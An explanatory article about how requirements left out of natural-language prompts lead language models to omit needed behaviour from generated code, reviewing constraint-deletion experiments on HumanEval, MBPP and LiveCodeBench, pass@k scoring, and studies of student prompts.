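# How omissions in natural-language prompts lead language models to drop required features from generated code

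## What it means for a prompt to leave out a requirement

A large language model that generates code takes a description in ordinary language, the prompt, and returns a program. The description is nearly always shorter than the list of things the program has to do. The model fills in the difference, and the program that comes back may lack something the user needed. Suppose someone types this request:

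> Write a Python function that transfers money from one account to another.

A model could reasonably return the following:

```python
def transfer(source, target, amount):
    source.balance -= amount
    target.balance += amount
```

The function does what the sentence asks. It also lets an account holding 50 euros send 80, which leaves the balance at −30. Given an amount of −20, it moves 20 euros from the target account to the sender's. If transfers of 40 and 30 euros leave an account of 100 at the same time, both may read the balance as 100 before either updates it. The account then ends at 60 or 70 euros instead of 30, although the recipients have received the full 70. The function also keeps no log, so nobody can trace the transfers afterwards. A bank would want the function to handle insufficient funds, negative amounts and simultaneous transfers, and to log each transfer, but the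 user mentioned none of these.

Each of the four is a requirement, meaning one behaviour or property that the finished program must have, small enough to check by itself. A requirement is stated if the user wrote it into the prompt, and unstated if the user expects the program to meet it without having written it down. Standards bodies differ on whether an unstated requirement is a requirement at all. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the international standard for requirements engineering, defines a requirement as a "statement which translates or expresses a need", which excludes anything unwritten. The quality-management standard ISO 9000:2015, quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Requirement*, includes any "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory", and a note adds that satisfying a customer can mean meeting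 an expectation that is none of these. The wider definition suits generated code better, because an overdraft bug costs a bank money whether or not its employee mentioned overdrafts in the prompt.

Some unstated requirements are much easier to infer than others. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how benchmarks grade coding agents, which are models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. It counts requirements as implicit when they follow from the prompt together with the documented behaviour of the existing code. Anyone familiar with bank accounts could infer that a transfer should fail when the account doesn't hold enough money, but no one could infer the log entry from the request alone, because many correct transfer functions keep no log.

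### Incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory prompts

A prompt is incomplete if it omits at least one requirement that the user needs the program to meet. Prompts can also go wrong in their wording or their logic. Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, call a description ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation and contradictory if some of its statements conflict. The transfer request can show all three defects:

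| Defect | Variant of the request | What the text leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete | "Transfer money from one account to another." | What happens when the balance is too small |
| Ambiguous | "Transfer the money, but don't let the balance get too low." | Whether "too low" means below zero or below some agreed minimum |
| Contradictory | "Refuse any transfer larger than the balance, and never refuse a transfer." | Which instruction wins |

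Larbi and colleagues call a description incomplete unless it defines the response to every realizable class of input in every realizable situation. This test is stricter than asking whether the description covers what the user needs. Almost every request people type fails it, including many where the user would be happy with whatever the program did in the unspecified cases. Judging by the user's needs avoids this problem, but whether a prompt is incomplete then depends on information outside the prompt, which a researcher has to supply, usually in the form of tests.

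Larbi and colleagues tested a model on one exercise, computing the volume of a triangular prism, with incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory descriptions. Given the original description, the model wrote a correct function that multiplied the triangle's area by the length. When they dropped the word "triangular", it wrote a function that relied on the caller to supply the base area. When they used an ambiguous description of a three-sided form stretched across a distance, it wrote a function that computed only the area of a triangle. When they mixed a request for code output with one for a textual formula, it wrote a function that returned both instead of a single value.

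These defects overlap more than the table shows. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, discuss a task that asks for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the task's tests accepted only the largest whole number. Richter and Papadakis classify the task as ambiguous. It could also be called an omission, since adding "whole" before "number" would have made the requirement clear. The broader term "underspecified" covers such cases because it applies to any prompt that several programs with different behaviour would satisfy, whatever the reason.

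### Why the model has to guess

Richter and Papadakis formalize this as a description *d* that admits a set of feasible interpretations, I(*d*) = {P₁, P₂, …}, including the program the user intended, P\*. The set grows quickly. If the balance is too low, a transfer function might raise an error, return "false", send whatever money is there, or allow the overdraft. It might reject a negative amount, drop the minus sign, or transfer money in the opposite direction. It might or might not keep a log. These choices give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 programs with different behaviour, all compatible with the one-sentence request, without counting the ways to handle simultaneous transfers.

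A language model picks one of the programs that fit the prompt without comparing them. It writes the program piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and what it has written so far, so the result is a program that is likely given that text. Even where a specification doesn't say what should happen, the program will do something. The three-line function above contains no overdraft rule, but it still does something definite when a withdrawal exceeds the balance.

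The likely output is often also what the user wanted. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) assembled 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some of them out of each prompt, and checked whether the outputs met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The rate was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones, which apply only to some inputs. The tasks were explaining code, advising travellers and describing products, so the percentages don't carry over directly to programs. The pattern is still worrying for code, where so many requirements are conditional, such as the overdraft rule, which matters only when the balance is too small.

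Models may also guess less accurately about local rules than about common ones. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) argues that unwritten needs rarely appear in training data, and that models are more accurate on topics with more relevant training documents. This is an inference from other findings, not the result of an experiment on code. In the example, it suggests that a model will know about overdrafts, which many textbooks cover, but not which log format a particular bank uses.

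When a model guesses at a missing requirement, nothing in ordinary generation makes it report the guess. The likely continuation of a request for a function is a function. Larbi and colleagues tested whether models could at least recognise a defective description when asked directly. They showed GPT-4 and six open models 300 intact and 300 damaged descriptions and scored the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best model reached 0.47 and the weakest fell slightly below zero. Those models are old by now, and current ones may well do better. But the test was easier in one respect than ordinary use, where the user's request doesn't tell the model to look for a defect. *PRAXIS* (2026), a study of coding agents working in existing projects, describes an agent that didn't know an unwritten convention of the project and had no cue to investigate further. It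 submitted a well-formed implementation with full confidence and failed every test. Developers have to add a step, known as clarification, if they want a system to ask the user questions first.

A model can leave out a feature even when the prompt asks for it. Suppose the user had written "refuse the transfer if the balance is too small, and log every transfer", and the program checked the balance but logged nothing. A dropped feature is required behaviour that is absent from the program, whether or not the prompt stated it. Models drop features despite a full prompt often enough to matter, since Yao and colleagues found that 34.4% of the agent submissions that had passed their benchmarks' tests violated a requirement the task stated or implied. The log is empty whether or not the prompt mentioned logging, so the user has to read the prompt as well as the program to tell which happened. Adding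 the missing sentence helps with an omission but does nothing for a requirement that was already in the prompt.

### Why people leave requirements out

People often leave things out in conversation, and listeners usually fill them in. The philosopher Paul Grice described this practice in two maxims of quantity, reproduced in the course handout *Grice's System*: be as informative as the exchange requires, and "do not make your contribution more informative than is required". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barb says she has to work, and competent speakers immediately understand that she also means she is not going to Paul's party. Similarly, a colleague at the bank who received the transfer request would add the overdraft check without being asked.

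People carry the habit over to models. Developers write prompts expecting the model to fill gaps with common sense, Yang and colleagues observe, so they begin with a minimal version and add an instruction whenever they see something go wrong. This works badly for rare conditions. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many outputs a developer must inspect to discover an unstated requirement with probability *s*:

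N = log(1 − *s*) / log(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the chance that any one output reveals the problem. It equals the chance that the requirement applies, times the chance that the program violates it, times the chance that the developer notices. If one trial transfer in a hundred exceeds the balance, the function always mishandles it, and the developer always notices, then *p* is 0.01. Being 95% sure of finding the fault would then take 299 trial transfers, which few people would run before accepting a three-line function.

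Some requirements, like working brakes in a car, are so basic that mentioning them feels silly. Other requirements are hard for users to write down even when someone asks. Requirements engineers call this tacit knowledge, and *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* says people keep it to themselves because they don't realise they have it or struggle to put it into words. *PRAXIS* adds that developers absorb a project's conventions by working in it for a long time, and that it is impractical to expect them to write out every one.

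*RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark built on realistic requests to coding agents, also mentions that the user may be unclear about the intended behaviour. This case is worse than the others because, if the bank has not decided what should happen to a transfer when the money runs short, there is no intended program yet for the model to match.

### Hidden tests and pass@1

Researchers check for missing features by running the program against hidden tests, which the model does not see while writing the code. Usually, as in *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), the model receives a description and a few example inputs with their outputs, and researchers use a larger set of hidden tests to determine whether its program is correct. The three-line version of the transfer function, for example, would fail a hidden test that checks whether trying to send 80 euros from an account holding 50 produces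 an error and leaves both balances unchanged.

Tests are an imperfect stand-in for what the user needs. If no test attempts an overdraft, the three-line version passes and the dropped feature goes unnoticed. Conversely, a test that requires an error will fail a function that returns "false" on a shortfall, even though that function protects the money.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks on which a single generated program passes every test. There is no partial credit: a program that handles three of the four requirements in the transfer example scores the same as one that handles none, provided the tests cover all four. Pass@1 belongs to a family of scores, pass@*k*, in which a model gets *k* attempts at each task and succeeds if any of them passes. Generating exactly *k* programs and looking at the result gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating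 Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore generate a larger number *n* for each task, count the *c* that pass, and calculate

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

before averaging over all tasks. C(*a*, *b*) stands for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that *k* programs picked at random from the *n* are all wrong.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for the transfer request, and three of them refuse overdrafts as the tests require. For *k* = 1, seven of the ten programs fail, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.3. For *k* = 2, there are 45 possible pairs, and in 21 of them both programs fail, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate, 1 − 0.7², which gives 0.51, is biased. The score is higher at *k* = 2 because the model gets two guesses, not because it understands the request better,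 and a user benefits from the second guess only if they have tests to pick out the program that passes. A user who left out the overdraft rule has no such tests, so pass@1 is closer to what that user gets.

Much of the research on incomplete prompts takes its tasks from three benchmarks. HumanEval (Chen and colleagues, 2021) has 164 hand-written Python problems with short descriptions and an average of 7.7 tests each. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) has 974 beginners' exercises, each with three tests, that Austin, Odena and colleagues gathered from crowdworkers for *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). The prompts in that paper included the tests. LiveCodeBench (Jain and colleagues) contains problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces contests. It records each problem's date, which lets researchers test a model only on problems that appeared after its training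 data ends.

Austin and colleagues told the crowdworkers who wrote MBPP's problem descriptions to make them clear enough that a person could turn them into code without asking questions. Some descriptions still lacked detail or were ambiguous, such as a request to count the squares in a rectangle. The researchers edited and checked 426 of the problems by hand. On 100 problems that appear in both versions of the dataset, their model's success rate rose from 63% with the original versions to 79% with the edited versions. The researchers also tidied up function signatures and corrected tests, so clearer descriptions can account for only part of the gain.

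HumanEval and MBPP are now of historical interest as measures of programming skill. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) reports a pass@1 of 96.3% on HumanEval for GPT-5-mini, a small model by current standards. A nearly solved benchmark is still useful for studying omissions. If a model solves almost every task from the full prompt, a researcher can remove one sentence from each prompt, keep the tests unchanged, and count the programs that stop passing. In the experiment by Akli and colleagues, that count averaged 24 HumanEval tasks per model.

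## Deleting one constraint from a programming task

In July 2025, Larbi and colleagues asked models to recognise defective task descriptions and also measured how much such descriptions worsened the models' code. They had GPT-4 write incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory versions of the HumanEval and MBPP descriptions. Five researchers read the results, judged 85% of them natural and found the intended defect in 93%. The team corrected the rest by hand. Seven models then wrote programs from each version: GPT-4, and one small and one large model from each of the CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5 families.

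Every model did worse on every kind of damaged description. These are the average losses in pass@1 across the seven models, in percentage points:

| Description | HumanEval | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete | 22 | 18 |
| Ambiguous | 27 | 17 |
| Contradictory | 61 | 25 |

The figures for contradictory prompts are hard to interpret. One MBPP task is to return the *n* smallest items in a dataset, and its contradictory version adds that the function should return only one item. A program that follows the added instruction fails because the tests still check for *n* items.

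The incomplete prompts have a different problem, because GPT-4 often removed several things at once. One HumanEval task gives a function name, the types of its inputs, two worked examples, and a request for the greatest common divisor of two integers. The incomplete version asks for a program that calculates the common divisor of two values, which leaves out the name, the types and the examples as well as the word "greatest".

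A program can fail the tests without lacking any feature if it expects its inputs in another form. On MBPP, incomplete prompts lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by 19.1 points and the share of its programs that ran without an error by 13.9 points, so most of the loss came from crashes. On HumanEval, the same model's score fell by 24.9 points, but the share of programs that ran without an error fell by only 4.3 points. Most of that loss came from programs that ran normally and returned wrong answers, which is closer to what a user with an incomplete prompt has to worry about.

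### Removing one requirement at a time

Constraint deletion is a narrower version of the experiment in which the researcher removes a single stated requirement, so any change in the score should come from its absence. Akli and colleagues did this in April 2026 with ten models, on HumanEval and 1,055 tasks from LiveCodeBench.

GPT-5-mini made the deletions from a list of things it could remove: a numerical bound, an ordering rule, a condition on the input, the output for an edge case, a formula, a rule about errors, or the output format. For comparison, it also made two other versions of each prompt, one with vaguer wording ("arrange" for "sort", "filler" for "delimiter") and one with typing errors, such as misspellings and broken brackets.

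A different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, checked whether each deletion had removed one requirement and nothing else. On HumanEval, 89% of the deletions passed, and on LiveCodeBench, 85% did. Three researchers checked 100 altered prompts and largely agreed with the model, but their sample covered every kind of change and included only about eleven deletions per benchmark. The model also rated only 61% of the LiveCodeBench deletions as reading like something a developer might write.

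In the HumanEval task "intersperse", the original instruction is to insert a number between every two consecutive elements of a list. After the deletion, the instruction is only to insert the number into the list. Read by itself, this would allow a function that adds the number once at the end. But the prompt still contains a worked example, in which the list [1, 2, 3] and the number 4 give [1, 4, 2, 4, 3], and anyone who looks at it can recover the deleted rule.

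Averaged over the ten models, pass@1 changed as follows:

| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One constraint removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer wording | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing noise | −1.5 | −0.4 |

On HumanEval, deleting a constraint did not clearly hurt stronger models less than weaker ones. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 96% of the tasks with the full prompts, and each dropped 9.7 points after the deletion. CodeLlama-7B solved 37.2% with the full prompts and dropped 7.9 points. On LiveCodeBench, the changes ranged from a gain of 1.2 points for StarCoder2-15B to a loss of 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini.

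Typing noise may have a small effect only on reasonably capable models. Yu (2026), in *Prompt robustness in code generation*, ran a similar comparison on 200 MBPP tasks with CodeT5+, a much weaker model, and found that typing errors did more damage than omissions.

*Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same team, adds the MBPP benchmark, where deleting a constraint lowered scores by 5.1 to 10.8 points. The models lost fewer points than on HumanEval, but they also started lower, and on both benchmarks they lost about a sixth of their original score.

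Some of MBPP's original descriptions already leave out requirements. In the companion paper, the team trained a small classifier to detect missing requirements and ran it on 197 of these descriptions. It flagged 33, and three researchers who read those 33 agreed that 24 were underspecified. For tasks like these, constraint deletion measures the effect of one more omission in a prompt that was already incomplete.

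### Why LiveCodeBench scores barely moved

Akli and colleagues attribute the gap between the benchmarks to redundancy. A HumanEval prompt is a function signature and a short description, averaging 231 characters. A LiveCodeBench prompt is a full contest problem with a long description, constraints, input and output formats, and several worked samples. Much of this information appears more than once, so if a detail is deleted from one place, the model can find it in another.

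In one of the paper's LiveCodeBench tasks, the deleted words can be recovered from a sample answer. The original task asks for the smallest possible sum of an array of *n* distinct positive integers in which no two elements add up to *k*. The deletion removed "distinct positive", which is arguably two requirements. Taken literally, the new problem has no answer, because negative numbers can make the sum as low as you like. But one of the samples gives 3 as the answer for *n* = 2 and *k* = 6. This rules out negative numbers, and also repeats, because [1, 1] would have given 2. The only array left that fits is [1, 2], whose elements are distinct and positive.

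As further evidence, the team measured attention weights, which set how much each earlier piece of text contributes to a model's next prediction. On HumanEval, 60–86% of the weight fell on the description. On LiveCodeBench, 30–50% fell on the format section and the samples. This evidence is weak because the team took the measurements on the original prompts, so they don't show whether a model's attention shifts to the samples after a deletion. A large attention weight also doesn't establish that the model's answer depended on that text.

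It would be more convincing to delete a constraint and the samples that repeat it, separately and together, and compare the losses. A few results come near this:

- *StoryCoder* (2026), a study of rewriting programming problems as narratives, removed the worked examples from the prompts it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores fell with and without the rewriting, so the examples do carry information that the model uses. No constraint was missing from the text, though.
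- Four models took part in both Luxembourg experiments on HumanEval. They lost 19.7 points on average with the incomplete prompts of Larbi and colleagues, which often lacked examples and types too, and 10.7 points when a single constraint was missing. Redundancy predicts this, but so does the plain fact that the first set of prompts had lost more.
- Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, found that models tolerate changes to a description less well when the task is more complex. Contest problems are harder than HumanEval's exercises, so difficulty alone should have made LiveCodeBench the more fragile benchmark.

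HumanEval prompts, such as "intersperse", also include worked examples, yet the models still lost 11.8 points there. Having the rule in an example is evidently not always enough.

### Gains and losses behind the average

An average change near zero can mean that nothing happened, or that many programs changed in both directions. To find out, Akli and colleagues compared each model's result on each task before and after the change. A pass-to-fail case is a task the model solved from the original prompt and failed from the altered one, and a fail-to-pass case is the reverse. Adding up their counts for all ten models gives this:

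| Change | Benchmark | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Pooled ratio | Mean of the models' ratios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constraint removed | HumanEval | 47 | 240 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Constraint removed | LiveCodeBench | 294 | 387 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Vaguer wording | HumanEval | 79 | 195 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Vaguer wording | LiveCodeBench | 411 | 430 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The paper reports the ratios in the last column. Its headline claim that gains and losses nearly cancel on LiveCodeBench is based on the 0.99 for vaguer wording. For deletion the paper gives 0.89, which understates the harm because it is an average of ten ratios, so StarCoder2-15B, with 24 gains and 12 losses, counts as much as GPT-5-mini, with 65 gains and 105 losses. Pooling the cases gives 0.76, meaning that deleting a constraint broke about four programs for every three it fixed.

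The benchmarks differ less when only the programs that worked before the deletion are counted. Deletion broke 20% of these programs on HumanEval and 15% on LiveCodeBench, a much smaller difference than that between the average drops of 11.8 and 0.9 points. For Claude Sonnet 4, the two shares were almost the same, at 12% and 13%. GPT-5-mini lost a larger share of its working programs on LiveCodeBench (19%) than on HumanEval (11%). The average drop on LiveCodeBench was near zero because the ten models solved far fewer of its tasks to begin with, which left fewer programs to break, and because some of the many failing programs started to pass.

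These results don't quite rule out the redundancy explanation, because LiveCodeBench results seem to be unstable under any change to the prompt. The paper's totals for the three kinds of change leave roughly 300 gains and 340 losses for typing noise, nearly as many as for deletion. Misspellings and broken brackets therefore broke about 13% of the working programs, compared with 15% for a missing constraint. On HumanEval, by contrast, deletion lowered the score by eight times as many points as typing noise did. So on LiveCodeBench, deleting a constraint did little more damage than typing noise, as redundancy would predict. The same pattern would appear if many of the deleted constraints were irrelevant to the program.

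### When a deletion fixes the program

In the paper's most striking example, the program must find the shortest journey that visits every city in a road network, where each road joins two cities and has a length. The model wrote an incorrect program when given the original prompt. It wrote a correct one when the only change was to delete the line saying that road lengths lie between 1 and 10⁹.

The network has no loops, so a traveller who visits every city and returns home uses each road twice. If the traveller can stop anywhere, they save the trip back, and they save the most by starting and finishing at the two cities farthest apart. The answer is therefore twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path between any two cities. The wrong program subtracted the longest single road instead.

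Three roads of length 2, 3 and 4 that meet in one city show the difference. Twice the total length is 18, the longest path is 3 + 4 = 7, and the right answer is 18 − 7 = 11. The wrong program computes 18 − 4 = 14. Akli and colleagues report the same values for the sample in the prompt, so running that sample once would have exposed the error.

Their explanation is that the bound, together with a "Beware overflow" note in the sample, steered the model towards a memorised formula. This is possible, but the deletion covered only the bound, so the note should still have been in the prompt. They also say that the wrong formula is correct for star-shaped networks, but the three roads above form a star for which it fails. Nobody reran the original prompt to see how often the model makes this mistake even with the bound included.

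The team looked for causes in all 54 cases where a deletion turned a failure by Claude Sonnet 4 into a pass:

| Suggested cause of the original failure | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The constraint prompted code that read the input in the wrong format | 21 | 39% |
| The constraint prompted the wrong algorithm | 19 | 35% |
| The constraint prompted an optimisation with a bug in it | 9 | 17% |
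| No identifiable link | 4 | 7% |
| The constraint matched a memorised but wrong template | 1 | 2% |

In the largest group, the algorithm was right but the model had misread how the contest supplies its data. People assigned these categories by comparing pairs of prompts and programs, and it's easy to find a plausible explanation for a pair when you already know which program passed. The authors call the study exploratory and say that confirming the causes would take controlled experiments.

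Different models gained on some of the same tasks, which the paper offers as evidence that the gains aren't accidents, but chance would produce about as much overlap. For deletion, 27 tasks improved in at least two models, and in 14 of these no other model got worse. If each model's share of the 294 gains had fallen at random among the 1,055 tasks, about 31 tasks would have improved in two or more models. The observed 27 is therefore no evidence of a shared cause. Some constraints may well mislead models, and the road task may be a real case, but the experiment gives no way to distinguish such cases from luck.

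### Deleted bounds and needed features

Even if all these gains were real, they would be weak evidence about the effect of leaving out features. The upper limit on road lengths is a guarantee about the input. It helps a programmer choose a fast enough algorithm or a large enough number type, though Python's integers can already be as large as memory allows. The finished program doesn't have to do anything about the limit, whereas leaving out the overdraft rule in a bank transfer removes a behaviour that the user will miss.

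In 20 of the 27 tasks that improved in two or more models, the deleted constraint was a limit on the size or value of the input. Akli and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the harmful deletions or for all 1,055, so we can't work out how much harm deleting a needed behaviour does on LiveCodeBench. Other deletions are harmless because the obvious guess is right. One MBPP task asks for a function that sorts a matrix in ascending order of its row sums, and the altered version omits "in ascending order", which most programmers would assume.

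In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort deletions by how they affect an agent's results. They remove one or two pieces of information from a task for a coding or office agent and run the agent several times. If it always fails, they class the missing information as critical. They call the deletion divergent if the agent succeeds on some runs and reaches a different result on others, and benign if it reliably succeeds. They also set aside deletions that produce a different but complete task, as when "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users".

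Of 233 candidate deletions from tasks set in a simulated software company, 146 were critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 created a new task. The procedure favours deleting information that looks important and hard to guess, so these proportions don't describe omissions in general. They show how much the result of a deletion experiment depends on what the researcher chooses to delete.

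The measured effect of deleting a constraint also depends on what the tests check. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 tasks with rules about what they were allowed to do, such as which files they could open. When the rules were vague or missing, the agents' task completion fell by only 2.1 points, but their compliance with the rules fell by 73.0 points. HumanEval and LiveCodeBench check only a program's output, so a similar loss of compliance would not lower pass@1.

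Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, also found that stating requirements helps when people write the prompts. They had 72 participants write Python programs with a language model. Participants who had to spell out constraints, edge cases, tie-breaking rules and error handling had 47.2% fewer hidden-test failures. A light prompt structure without those details reduced failures by only 8.7%.

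### Repetitions on newer models

Most of the models in the deletion experiment date from 2023 and 2024. The two strongest, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini, came out in 2025 and are now well behind the best. Richter and Papadakis reused the altered prompts in July 2026, mainly to study repeated sampling, and their results for a single program per task serve as a partial repetition. They used a stricter set of HumanEval tests and 182 LiveCodeBench problems published from 2025 onwards. The table gives the change in pass@1, with the incomplete MBPP prompts from the July 2025 study in the last column:

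| Model | HumanEval, constraint removed | LiveCodeBench, constraint removed | MBPP, incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.0 | −2.3 | −40.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −12.7 | −2.9 | −43.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | −6.8 | −2.6 | −43.8 |

Scores again fell by more points on HumanEval than on LiveCodeBench, though the gap has narrowed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap disappears relative to the starting scores, since the model lost about 5% of its successes on HumanEval and 7% on LiveCodeBench. The MBPP losses are larger than any of the older models' losses, partly because the newer models solved 76–80% of the original tasks in this version of the benchmark and so had more successes to lose.

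The closest evidence for the models of late 2026 comes from much bigger tasks. In *FDE-Gym*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve a simulated company's working software, and scored the result from 0 for no improvement to 1 for matching an expert's solution. On 20 tasks, they compared full instructions with instructions that stated the problem but left out all the rules and constraints. Without the rules and constraints, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 0.82 to 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.74 to 0.45, and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.73 to 0.39.

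These agents could look for the missing rules in company documents or ask simulated staff, and the benchmark lowers their score for each question, so part of the drop in score comes from asking. The software also got worse. Before any deduction for questions, the three models' systems achieved 81–90% of the expert's improvement with the full instructions and 63–80% without the constraints.

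## Adding detail to a prompt step by step

In the deletion experiments, researchers started from a complete prompt and removed part of it, but people who use these models usually start with a short request and add to it when the program comes back wrong. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a grocery-bill exercise that shows the effect of each addition. The model has to write a Python function, `total_bill`, that receives a grocery list and a sales tax. In one test, the list contains six eggs at 0.99 each, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50 each, the tax is 0.07, and the correct answer is 15.44.

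Here is the exercise at three levels of detail. The two longer descriptions paraphrase one student's consecutive attempts.

| Description | Behaviour it secures | Still a guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Work out the total grocery bill." | The function returns a single total | What each entry in the list contains, and whether 0.07 is a rate or an amount of money |
| "Each entry has an item, a quantity and a price. Multiply quantity by price, add up the results, and multiply by one plus the tax rate." | Quantities count, and the tax applies to the whole bill as a rate | How many decimal places to return |
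| The same, plus "Shorten the result to two decimal places." | The total has no fractions of a cent | Whether to round or cut off, and what to do with negative quantities |

A program that follows the middle description exactly returns about 15.4401 and fails. The student saw the failure, added the sentence about decimal places, and passed. "Shorten" is still ambiguous, because one egg with 7% tax costs 1.0593, which becomes 1.06 if rounded and 1.05 if truncated. When calculated by hand, the exercise's three example bills come to the same amounts either way, so passing them doesn't show whether the program rounds or truncates.

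### From no description to a full one

*More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) measured how success rises with prompt detail on 284 tasks. The tasks were all of HumanEval and 120 problems from ParEval, a benchmark of scientific programming in C++. Half of the ParEval problems ask for serial code, and half ask for parallel code that uses OpenMP, an interface for splitting work among processors that share memory.

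Each task has 41 prompts. The barest contains only the function's header and any helper code, with no description at all. For the fullest, GPT-4.1 read a correct solution and described it step by step. The team checked that one of the test models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, could solve every task from these descriptions at least 80% of the time, and edited or regenerated the 25 that fell short. They then made 39 prompts of intermediate detail by cutting down the fullest one in three ways:

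- A small model summarised it in at most 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 words.
- A random selection kept 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its paragraphs, with four selections at each level.
- A mask hid a continuous block of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its sentences, at four different positions.

The ordering is only partial, because nobody can say whether a 50-word summary holds more detail than 40% of the paragraphs.

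Eight models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 families wrote one program for each prompt. All are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the shape of the curves matters more than their height. These are the pass@1 scores of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, with the benchmarks' original prompts for comparison:

| Benchmark | No description | 200-word summary | Full description | Original prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
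| HumanEval | 28.0% | 92.1% | 86.0% | 86.6% |
| ParEval, OpenMP | 48.3% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 66.7% |

On HumanEval, most of the gain came early. The model scored 79.9% with 50 words and 86.0% with 100. On the parallel tasks, the score kept rising after 200 words. The serial ParEval tasks fell in between, with 86.7% at 75 words, 90.0% at 150 and 98.3% with the full description. The parallel tasks started higher with no description, probably because names like `prefixSum` already identify a well-known operation.

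More text didn't always help. The HumanEval score was six points lower with the full description than with the 200-word summary, though that difference is only about ten tasks, with one program generated per task. Akli and colleagues also found that removing a constraint sometimes fixes a program, and very long lists of requirements can make results worse.

A short description that covers every step seems to work better than a longer one that leaves a step out. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 74.7% on HumanEval when given 80% of the paragraphs, less than it scored with the 50-word summary. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the selected paragraphs are also out of order in the example the paper prints.

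Some of the detail added to the prompts for the parallel tasks explains how to write the function rather than what it must do, so the 30-point gain on those tasks doesn't measure the effect of missing requirements alone. One ParEval task is to compute the inverse Fourier transform of a list of numbers. Its original prompt names the operation, specifies that the result should replace the input, and includes a worked example. The ten-word summary has no example but specifies using the forward transform "with conjugation and scaling". For anyone who knows what an inverse Fourier transform is, this adds a way to write the function but no new requirement.

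The fullest prompts add missing requirements and also help with the algorithm, so the experiment can't separate their effects. On HumanEval, a full description of the solution did no better than the original prompt, which suggests that the original prompts leave out little that this model needed.

### Missing facts and unusual words

Beginners' prompts are a better source of real omissions because nobody wrote them from a solution. Lucchetti and colleagues used StudentEval, a public collection of 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken only one programming course. Each student saw a function's header and three to five tests, and described the function in words. An early OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, then wrote a program without seeing the tests. If the program failed the tests, the student could try again or move on.

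Beginners may fail at this because they describe the right behaviour in words the model misinterprets, or because they leave out necessary facts.

To test the first explanation, the team tagged references to 12 common concepts, such as strings, lists and loops, in 953 prompts. They replaced one term at a time, using 65 terms that students use, and compared the pass rates of GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models before and after. Replacing a student's unusual term with the standard one never produced a reliable improvement. Some changes from a standard term to an unusual one lowered pass rates, such as calling a list a "set" or asking the function to "print" a value instead of returning it. But a set is a different data type from a list, and printing a value is different from returning it, so these changes alter what the prompt asks for as well as its style.

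To test the second, experienced teachers listed the facts, or "clues", that a prompt for each task should contain. `total_bill` has eight, including the structure of the list, the multiplication of price by quantity, and the rounding. For each of 290 sequences of attempts, the teachers then marked which clues the first prompt contained and which ones each edit added, deleted or reworded.

The researchers charted the attempts at each task as a graph. Each circle stands for one set of test results, so all programs that fail in the same way share a circle. Arrows show each student's path from one result to the next, and each arrow is labelled with the clues that changed in the prompt. A loop means that a student rewrote the prompt and got the same wrong answers again.

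The table shows how often a student's final prompt led to a correct program, first with the original model and then with newer ones:

| Model | All clues present | At least one missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| code-davinci-002 | 90% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 46% |

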